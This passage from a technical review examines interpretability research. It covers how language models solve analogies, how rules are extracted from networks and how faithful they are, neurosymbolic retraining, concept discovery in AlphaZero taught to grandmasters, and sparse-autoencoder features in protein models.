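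Xu and colleagues also show that two-step reasoning, or composition, can work in the same way. Their models learned to infer "A leads to C" from "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" only when the training data also included examples in which B leads to itself. GPT-2 made the inference 99.7% of the time with these examples and never without them. Minegishi and colleagues, by contrast, found composition easier than analogy and largely independent of it. But their training data included many composed facts, while Xu and colleagues' included none, so the two studies tested different abilities.

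The furniture inference is hardly an analogy by Gentner's definition, since it transfers an attribute between similar objects. It is closer to ordinary generalisation. It also risks errors, because the same mechanism would classify bats as birds on the grounds that both have wings.

### Attention heads that track roles

When the objects are new in every prompt, a model can't rely on representations that training has already aligned. It has to work out the objects' roles from the prompt itself, as the Gemma and Llama models did. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied such a task in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contains two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an incomplete third:

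cup tree cup; lamp road lamp; sky pen …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "sky". Under the other pattern, ABB, it would be "pen". The model answered correctly 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads work in sequence to produce the answer.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads look back from the third word of each example to the word it repeats. They record that word's place ("first") more than its identity ("cup").
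2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt look at those recorded places and predict that the next word should also repeat the first.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the first word of the last example, "sky".

The main evidence comes from patching, which here means copying a head's output from a second prompt into the first. The second prompt uses the same words in the ABB pattern, "tree cup cup; road lamp lamp; pen sky", and its correct answer is also "sky". If the head carries the answer, patching should leave "sky" unchanged, but if it carries the pattern, the answer should change to "pen". Patching the first two groups of heads pushed the model towards "pen". To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern and swapped only the last two words.

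Ablation supported the same conclusion. When the researchers removed the most important heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, but they had to remove almost all of the least important heads from the same layers to get the same result. The samples were small (20 prompts for patching and 20 others for ablation), but this is still stronger causal evidence than the other studies offer.

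The heads' importance for symbolic induction correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with their importance for function vectors, the task representations that can make a model give antonyms or translations. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the format of the prompt, so the symbols are probably not fully abstract either. Yang and colleagues themselves found that the heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular words.

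Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on a similar task with one example per prompt. To test for symbols, they took the activation at the third word, subtracted the average activation for one pattern and added the average for the other. The flip rate is how often this change switches the answer to the one that fits the other pattern.

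The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. With two patterns, it was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 and close to 100% for 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words to 95%. In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to role A and others to role B during training. As the share of restricted words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, but accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed near its maximum. So we can't tell from high accuracy on familiar data whether a model uses symbols. Reversing the words' roles is a better test, and models trained with a small vocabulary or with fully restricted words failed it.

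The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of transformers that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Simple networks without attention showed the same signs. The small transformers applied the pattern differently from Llama 3 70B. They had symbol abstraction heads, but used a rotation in place of the later two groups. They held the two words of the incomplete example in separate parts of the activation vector, and the pattern determined whether the model rotated these parts to put the right word where the output layer would read it.

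### Where the accounts agree

In all of these accounts, the model has a representation of a relation, role or shared property that is partly separate from the particular objects. It combines this representation with information about the new object to produce the answer. Three of the studies also found that whether the ability appears can depend on the training data or the order in which the model learns it.

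The accounts may differ on how the model applies the mapping because the tasks differ. Adding a vector can work when two sets of objects correspond, whether the model aligned them during training or within the prompt. In the task with random words, no single vector leads from each question to its answer, so the model needs something like a pointer to a place in the prompt. Such pointers also record roles, which a single direction does not. But a pattern like ABA has only one relation, "same as". None of the studies shows a model choosing between competing relations and preferring a connected system of relations, as people do when they compare the solar system with the atom.

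Most of the evidence also comes from models far smaller than those in use. The largest was Llama 3 70B, the other pretrained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and some of the clearest results come from networks with a single layer. The strongest current models also write out much of their work. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, which rules they followed and which moves to make next. Methods that trace how a model predicts one word would miss any part of the mapping that the model had already worked out and written down.

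## Reasoning with extracted knowledge in a symbolic system

A symbolic reasoner is a program that derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules, so a person can read each step. Because it can't use a neural network's activations directly, someone first has to turn what the network has learned into if-then rules, a logical theory about its concepts, or constraints that link those concepts to the network's answers.

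### Rules from a network's answers

Rule extraction goes back to the late 1980s, according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). Gallant built expert systems from simple networks whose units stood for combinations of conditions. A later system, KBANN, built existing knowledge about a subject into a network, trained the network on examples and then extracted the revised rules. Towell and Shavlik developed a more systematic way to read rules from a network's weights.

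*Bern2Edge* (2026) divides extraction methods into pedagogical ones, which learn rules from a network's answers, and decompositional ones, which use its internal parts. The best-known pedagogical method is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, by querying the network, as *CORTEX* (2025) notes. The procedure has four steps:

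1. The network labels a set of examples. The tree learns to predict these labels, whether or not they are correct.
2. The method picks the question that best separates examples with different labels.
3. If too few examples remain on a branch, the method generates new ones that fit the branch, and the network labels them.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 until each branch has a clear answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

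Suppose a network labels 40 of 100 photographs "street", including 33 of the 35 with a crosswalk and 7 of the 65 without one. A tree that tests only for a crosswalk then agrees with the network on 33 + 58 = 91 photographs. Step 3 matters in deeper trees because fewer examples reach each branch. After five tests that each divide the examples evenly, 1,000 examples leave only about 31 per branch, but the method can generate as many new ones as needed for the network to label.

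A decision tree that picks one question at a time can miss conditions that matter only in combination. In the exclusive-or problem, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, so knowing either condition alone may not help. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested C5.0, a standard tree learner, on a network trained for this problem. The rules from C5.0 agreed with the network only 53.0% of the time.

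### Rules from a network's parts

Decompositional methods can do better here because the network's neurons may already combine the conditions. DeepRED describes a network layer by layer with decision trees, and ECLAIRE makes this approach practical for larger networks. NeuroLogic, proposed by Geng and colleagues, uses a single layer that the user chooses.

It first looks for neurons that separate one class from the others. For each neuron and class, it picks the threshold t with the highest purity:

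purity(t) = (share of the class at or above t) + (share of other inputs below t)

If a neuron reaches its threshold on 90 of 100 street photographs and stays below it on 160 of 200 others, purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Purity is 2 for a perfect threshold and 1 for an uninformative one. The method keeps the neurons with the highest purity and turns each into a predicate, a statement that is true or false of an input, such as p₁ for "neuron 1 reaches its threshold".

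Next, it records which combinations of predicates occur in the class. Suppose street photographs produce only two combinations, one with p₁, p₂ and p₃ all true and one with only p₁ and p₂ true. The rule is "(p₁ and p₂ and p₃) or (p₁ and p₂ and not p₃)", which simplifies to "p₁ and p₂". Real neurons produce less regular combinations, so Geng and colleagues use a decision tree to find a shorter rule that still separates the classes.

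The last step is to say what p₁ means. For tabular data, the method learns a second rule that predicts p₁ from the inputs. For text, it masks a keyword and, if p₁ becomes false, links p₁ to that keyword.

The table compares the methods on exclusive-or and MAGIC, a telescope dataset. Fidelity is how often the rules and the network agree, and a clause is one combination of conditions. CGXplain is another decompositional method.

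| Method | Exclusive-or: fidelity | Exclusive-or: clauses | MAGIC: fidelity | MAGIC: accuracy | MAGIC: clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 53.0% | 1 | 85.4% | 82.8% | 58 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 87.4% | 84.6% | 392 |
| CGXplain | 92.4% | 4 | 91.5% | 84.4% | 7 |
| NeuroLogic | 90.3% | 11 | 90.8% | 84.6% | 6 |

All three decompositional methods handled exclusive-or. NeuroLogic was the fastest, but CGXplain was slightly more faithful on both problems. Counting clauses understates how much reading NeuroLogic's short rules require, because each predicate needs its own explanation.

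Another approach is to design the network so that the rules extracted from it can be exact. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth ranges from 0 to 1, and "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1). A neuron with weights 1 and 1 and constant −1 computes this value. If every neuron matches a logical formula, the whole network can be written as a formula with perfect fidelity. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* develops such networks, but the approach doesn't give exact rules for networks trained without this restriction.

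### Fidelity and accuracy

High fidelity does not guarantee that rules are correct. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and the extracted rules agree with it on 930. In each of the 70 disagreements, either the network or the rules must be right. If the network is right every time, the rules get 900 − 70 = 830 right. If the rules are right every time, they get 970. In general, with network accuracy a and fidelity f,

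a − (1 − f) ≤ accuracy of the rules ≤ a + (1 − f).

The better end of the range depends on what the rules are for. Rules that get 970 cases right predict better than the network, but they reproduce only 30 of its 100 errors, so they reveal little about how it fails. Rules that get 830 right reproduce all 100 errors and make 70 more. Anyone extracting rules to find a network's mistakes should therefore also report fidelity on the cases the network got wrong.

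The accuracies of a network and its extracted program also put upper and lower bounds on the program's fidelity, the share of cases where the two agree. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports 96.3% accuracy for the network and 94% for the extracted logic program. If both figures come from the same cases, fidelity is between 90.3% and 97.7%. A decision tree trained directly on the data reached only 84.4%, so learning from the network may have helped find better rules, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

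Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a linear model to imitate a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The linear model explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. The gap between the two linear models is suspiciously large. If both were the best possible linear fits to the test data, adding a linear correction to the network would raise the variation it explains from 87% to about 98%. Part of the gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

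A second example, with house prices, avoids this problem. The imitation matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas. It predicted actual prices worse than the network in middle-income areas but better in high-income areas, which were outside the network's training data.

Fidelity on a sample also doesn't prove that a rule always holds. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement

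φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)),

which means that whenever input x meets condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets condition ψ. A single exception makes it false. If 1,000 random inputs that meet φ produce no exception, the true exception rate could still be about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Where rare exceptions are dangerous, the rule needs a mathematical proof that covers every input.

### Logical theories over extracted concepts

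While concept induction names one neuron at a time, inductive logic programming searches for rules that connect many concepts to a network's classes. Ferreira dos Santos (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, applied it to an image classifier, ResNet-152:

1. GPT-4 listed features, surroundings and broader categories for each class. This gave 175 candidate concepts and relations for CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object and animal, and 661 for Action40, which shows people doing 40 activities.
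2. CLIP-Dissect matched these candidates to the classifier's neurons.
3. For each picture, the ten concepts with the strongest neurons became facts, such as "gloves".
4. A program called FastLAS searched for rules that lead from these facts to the picture's correct class.
5. A logic solver applied the rules to new pictures.

In step 4, FastLAS looks for the set of rules H with the lowest score:

score(H) = length of H + total penalty for the examples that H gets wrong

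Suppose a rule of length 3 gets four examples wrong, each with a penalty of 1, for a score of 7. Adding a second rule of length 3 that corrects all four lowers the score to 6, so FastLAS keeps it. If the second rule corrected only two, the score would rise to 8 and FastLAS would leave it out.

The table shows accuracy after training on 4,000 pictures. The concept bottleneck and the linear classifier also work from extracted concepts.

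| Method | CIFAR-10 | Action40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from FastLAS | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 89.7% | 5.5% |
| Linear classifier | 67.5% | 71.8% |

The rules did badly on both datasets, even though the solver could return up to five classes and was counted correct if one of them was right. Ferreira dos Santos attributes this partly to concepts that overlap between classes. "Shaped object", for example, appeared in almost every Action40 class. One sample rule infers "riding a bike" from "body strength" and "gloves", which would also fit many climbers. Turning activations into ten facts per picture also discards the strength of each concept, which a linear classifier can use.

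FastLAS learned from the correct classes instead of the network's predictions, so these figures measure the rules' accuracy. They show that these facts were a poor basis for classification, but they don't measure fidelity, which is how closely the rules match the network's predictions.

### Writing a rule back into the network

A reasoner can also send knowledge back to the neural network. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and Garcez (2024) queried GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in a logical language and then retrained it to follow a new rule.

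They first trained linear probes for concepts such as "stripe" and "equid" (the horse family), using 150 pictures of each concept and as many without it. Each probe's output, between 0 and 1, became the degree to which a statement is true. Fuzzy logic then combines these values. One common version uses

a and b = ab
not a = 1 − a
a implies b = 1 − a + ab.

If a picture scores 0.9 for "equid", 0.9 for "stripe" and 0.8 for "zebra", then "equid and stripe" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "equid and stripe implies zebra" scores 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.84. Over 3,000 pictures, this rule scored 0.98. But an implication is also true whenever its condition is false. If 2,900 of the pictures showed no striped equid, a plain average would be at least 0.97 even if the network never output "zebra". The score should therefore use only pictures that meet the condition.

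The network classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, as a zebra. Wagner and Garcez added the rule that a striped equid that is not black and white is not a zebra. This rule initially scored 0.09. They then retrained the network to make the rule more true, and after five iterations the rule scored 0.94. The picture then scored 0.08 for "zebra" and still scored 0.97 for "equid and stripe".

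That last number matters because a network could also satisfy the rule by no longer recognising the quagga's stripes. Wagner and Garcez call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut, in which the network satisfies the logic but its concepts no longer mean what people intended. The quagga's scores are evidence against a shortcut, but only for this one picture. A fuller test would check other brown striped animals and whether the network still recognises ordinary zebras.

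### The argument for explicit symbols

Sheth and colleagues argue more broadly for such combinations. In their view, neural networks are good at perception, but abstraction, analogy and planning draw on knowledge beyond the available data. A knowledge graph represents this knowledge explicitly, so a program can apply a general category to a new case or match the relations in two different domains. People can correct a fact without retraining a network, and they can trace a decision from its inputs through each intermediate step and compare it with a medical guideline or a law. Even if a neural network learns to abstract, draw analogies and plan from data alone, its opacity makes these abilities hard to evaluate reliably.

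The argument about tracing decisions is strong, but Sheth and colleagues offer little evidence that explicit symbols improve reasoning. They grade four kinds of system as low, medium or high on abilities such as analogy and planning, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. The systems that train neural and symbolic parts together get the highest grades.

Their only figure comes from mental health, where they report that experts were satisfied with a jointly trained system in 70% of assessments, compared with 47% for language models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They cite *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022), which does not contain this comparison. The numbers appear in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023), but there they measure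 agreement with users, and the 47% is for other explanation methods, not a language model.

The 2023 study found text-davinci-003 to be the most accurate model on both of its datasets. The model answered each question in a clinical questionnaire, and fixed rules turned the answers into an assessment. The smaller models also improved when they used the questionnaire's rules, by up to 14% on one dataset and 23% on the other. These results support combining neural networks with explicit rules, but they are not evidence for extracting rules from a network, because clinicians wrote the rules.

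### Analogies over knowledge graphs

Explicit symbols should suit analogy well, because in Gentner's account analogy matches relations between objects. *Why Do We Need Neuro-Symbolic AI to Model Pragmatic Analogies?* (Wijesiriwardene, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for longer analogies, such as one between the Trojan horse and malicious software. The system would turn each text into a graph, add missing background from existing knowledge graphs, and match objects, relations and whole groups of relations. For example, it would match "the citizens of Troy give the horse access" with "an employee accepts harmless-looking software" as two cases of naive behaviour.

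Searching for the right way to match objects between two stories is difficult, because ten objects in each story can be paired one-to-one in 3.6 million ways. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues describe a design but report no experiments. Their claim that language models handle complex analogies poorly dates from 2023.

Lippolis, Nuzzolese and Gangemi (2025), in *Enhancing multimodal analogical reasoning with Logic Augmented Generation*, built and tested a related system for metaphors. A parser turns a sentence such as "Crime has infected communities everywhere" into a graph in which crime infects communities. The system links this graph to existing knowledge about word meanings and typical situations. A language model then extends the graph, following an ontology that defines a metaphor as two domains, such as crime and disease, and the property that connects them. For pictures, the system starts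 from a written description.

Across three tasks and four datasets, the system generally beat earlier methods, and it outperformed people at understanding visual metaphors. It was weaker on metaphors from specialised fields. The graph makes the proposed mapping easier to inspect, but finding the mapping depends heavily on the language model. Comparing the system with the same language model without the graph would measure what the graph contributes. In both projects, the graphs come from texts and existing databases, not from a network's activations, so neither project tests whether knowledge extracted from a network is good enough for analogy.

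### Proofs without an extracted layer

The strongest evidence against the need for an extracted symbolic layer comes from mathematics, where AI has been used to prove major conjectures without anyone extracting rules or a knowledge graph from the models' activations and passing them to a separate reasoner. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results found by AI that OpenAI released in October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the computer-checkable proof as 17.4 million lines.

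These proofs also count against Wagner and Garcez's conjecture that only reasoning in formal logic can reach conclusions beyond what a network can generalise to. Neural networks found the proofs, which cover infinitely many cases.

Defenders of neurosymbolic AI can reply that symbols were essential to these achievements. The models wrote formulas, and the program Lean checked many of the proofs by breaking them into steps simple enough to verify mechanically. Mättas and colleagues count a system as neurosymbolic if explicit symbols with defined operations take part in its learning or inference. A system whose proofs are checked this way can qualify, though calling an external tool is not enough by itself. The logician Jeremy Avigad says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision is the key to general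 intelligence.

The reply is right that checking is valuable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt in May 2026 to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into formal proofs was full of errors. Human mathematicians make mistakes too. While formalising a major theorem about symmetry, the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. But only about a third of OpenAI's October results came with formal proofs. A formal checker may help a model during training or while it searches for a proof, but the model still has to find the argument. The evidence therefore supports using symbols to write and check arguments, but it doesn't support the claim that symbols must be extracted from a network before it can reason.

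### What an audit needs

A formal proof lets people audit a result without knowing how the model found it or understanding the proof. They have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they intended, and the checker verifies the proof. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone.

Most decisions have no such checker. A hospital that uses a network to prioritise patients can't prove that each decision is correct, so an auditor needs to know what the decision depended on. Extracted rules can help, but rules with 93% fidelity give a different answer from the network in 70 of every 1,000 decisions, so they can't explain those. Even when the answers match, the network's decision may have depended on different factors from the ones in the rules.

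Alternatively, a symbolic system can make the decision by applying the rules, using the network only to detect the concepts in them. The record of the reasoning is then exact, but the reasoning can still start from false facts. If a guideline has six conditions and the network classifies each correctly for 95% of patients, with independent errors, it gets all six right for only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of patients. An audit therefore has to test the concept detectors as well as the logic.

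Auditing decisions with extracted rules also has to work for the auditors, and there is little evidence on whether it does. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano) reviewed 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks and found few that tested the explanations on people. A useful test would give auditors a set of decisions, some of them wrong, and measure whether the rules help them find the errors.

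## Extracting knowledge that people do not yet have

A reasoning program or an auditor can use a concept only after somebody has described it, and the description usually comes from existing knowledge. Such descriptions leave out anything a network has learned that people haven't. A new concept is in no ontology and has no labelled examples, and a pattern that matches every known concept poorly could be either a new concept or noise. Researchers therefore have to check whether the pattern helps another learner, whether it is missing from records of what people do, and whether predictions based on it hold for new data.

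The most complete attempt used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that probes can recover many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They posted an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

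### A vector for a plan

AlphaZero combines a network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept lies behind the preference and is more strongly present along the preferred line. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. They look for the vector v that

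minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates. Keeping this sum small leaves most coordinates at zero. If the plan works by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality. They also add conditions for rejected lines that branch off a few moves later. A vector of zeros satisfies the formula as printed, so a working version needs a margin, such as a difference of at least 1 between the two sides.

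Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the differences between their activations on the preferred line and the rejected line (preferred minus rejected) are (2, 1, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after two. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first neuron is more active on the preferred line at both points, so the other two get zero weight.

The main layer that Schut and colleagues examined has 16,384 neurons, and a few lines of play give far fewer conditions than that for a vector to satisfy. Some vector will almost always satisfy them, even if there is no single reason why the search preferred some lines over others. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and the case for one depends on later tests.

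To improve their chances of finding something new, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. They also chose layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that another chess network encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may hold the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

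The 2023 version also amplifies the vectors, a form of steering, to test whether they influence the network's play. Such influence would not show that a vector represents one coherent idea, or that the idea is new.

### Teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues count something as a concept only if examples of it help a weaker player. Their weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, saved during training. For each candidate vector, the test has four steps:

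1. Collect prototypes, which are other positions where the preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities.
2. As the student, take the latest saved network that agrees with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match AlphaZero's move probabilities.
4. Measure how often the two agree on the remaining prototypes.

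Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played these positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of its original training.

Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did, so part of the benefit may be that prototypes make better lessons in general. Suppose teaching with prototypes raises agreement by 40 points on the concept and 10 on random positions, while teaching with random positions raises it by 15 and 5. The prototypes' advantage is then 25 points on the concept and 5 on random positions, so about 20 points are specific to the concept.

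This stage, including the 20% rule, removed 97.6% of the candidates. The survivors then had to be new. Schut and colleagues collected activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and extracted the k main directions of each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty(v) = (error with the human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

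Each error is the squared distance between v and the closest weighted sum of the directions. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1, a human direction of (1, 0) leaves an error of 0.64 and an AlphaZero direction of (0, 1) leaves 0.36, so the novelty is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test and about 17 of those would also pass the novelty test.

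The novelty test favours AlphaZero, because the concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games. Running the test on vectors for well-known human concepts, extracted from the same games, would show how often a familiar concept passes. The test also compares games, which are an incomplete record of knowledge. Grandmasters may understand an idea they rarely get to use, or avoid a plan because it is too risky to calculate under time pressure.

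### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

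In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. This seemingly minor detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. On this concept, one grandmaster improved from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4.

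| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. The journal version gives it as 7 out of 15, but the 6-point gain it reports also fits a score out of 16. The total number of correct answers is 24 either way.

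Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The smallest standard error that fits these counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles is 0.32, which comes from five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 implied by the published figures. The gain is probably not pure luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

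The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after teaching, but the researchers assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, so any difference in difficulty is due to chance. A bigger problem is that no untaught group took both tests. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may simply learn to look for quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. They used lessons from random positions to control for general improvement in the student networks, but had no such control for the grandmasters. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have added one without recruiting anybody by also testing each player on concepts taught only to the others.

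"Correct" here means choosing AlphaZero's move. A player gets no credit for a different move that is nearly as strong, and can earn credit by copying AlphaZero's style without understanding the plan. Using a separate chess program to score how much each answer worsens the position would measure playing strength more directly.

We also don't know exactly what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what a concept's puzzles have in common. They linked their vectors to those of known chess concepts, and the concept in the bishop puzzle was connected to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links show that it is related to familiar ideas, but they don't define it. The study therefore offers tentative evidence that people can pick up a skill from a network's internal representations before anyone can put it into words.

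### Protein features with and without a match

Science has no equivalent of a chess program that is known to be right, but researchers can compare what a model has learned with large databases and run experiments. Proteins have received the most attention. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a small model called ESM-2 and compared the resulting features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what the parts of each protein do.

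Simon and Zou's scoring rule allows for the common case in which a feature is much more specific than the label. One feature is active at just two positions in a type of domain (a self-contained section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature has perfect precision but covers only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so its ordinary F1 score is 0.02. They instead define recall as the share of domains in which the feature is active at least once, which gives this feature a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 1.

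Simon and Zou counted a match when F1 exceeded 0.5 on both validation and held-out proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 of 10,240 features (25%) matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of a layer's 320 neurons (14%). They take the contrast in counts as strong evidence of superposition, but it partly reflects how many more features there are than neurons. The number of different concepts matched is a better comparison, up to 143 for features and 15 for neurons. Even so, a larger dictionary has more chances to find a match. Chance alone can't explain the result, because an autoencoder of the same size, trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, matched none of the concepts. Its features did detect individual amino acids, which are already visible in the input.

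Most features remain unmatched even with larger models and databases. *RumiFold* (2026) used 16,384 features and more than 9,000 labels, and matched 13.7% of the active features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The share of named features can be much higher if a language model writes the names. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 annotated all 16,384 features of an autoencoder, but that total counts every description GPT-5 wrote, whether or not it is right.

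An activation with no matching label may be an error, a gap in the database or a discovery. Simon and Zou found a feature for the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the corresponding Swiss-Prot label. According to a second database, InterPro, the remaining protein also contains the pattern, so its Swiss-Prot label was missing. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated this search and found at least 491 missing labels in a classification of protein structures. They also tested features on unannotated proteins from environmental samples, where 615 of 10,240 features (6%) consistently activated on parts with similar structures. This is evidence that those features represent something real, since the structures were not used to define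 them.

Supplying a missing label fills a gap in one database, but other people may already know the fact. New patterns are harder to confirm. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) looked for motifs, short patterns that give part of a protein its function. They trained an autoencoder to favour features that are active at several nearby positions. For each of 270 known motifs, they took the feature that best identified it. The median AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an autoencoder trained without this preference, and 114 motifs scored above 0.9. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates both medians, so the difference between them is more informative than the 0.88.

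The same dictionary has 6,421 features that are active on short, connected stretches, while the motif database lists about 350 motifs. Some of the extra features may be unknown motifs, and others may be variants of known ones or simple repeats. About 400 respond almost exclusively to a single amino acid. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* by Adams and colleagues (2025) proposes treating a feature as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism if it helps predict a protein's properties but matches no known function.

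Researchers can test such hypotheses against existing laboratory measurements. Hou and colleagues used measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains. They selected 1,404 features using 70% of the domains, then predicted the effects of mutations on the rest from those features alone. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.61 with the measurements, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 across the whole dataset. The selected features therefore carry information about stability that also applies to domains not used to select them. But this tests the features together, so it doesn't show what any one of them means. Hou and colleagues tested their designs for more stable proteins only on a computer.

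*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to producing individual hypotheses. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. Some of the features linked to heat resistance pointed to amino acids already known to stabilise them, and others to amino acids with no known role. A laboratory could change an amino acid from the second group and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature, using changes to randomly chosen amino acids as a control.

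### An unexpected signal in blood

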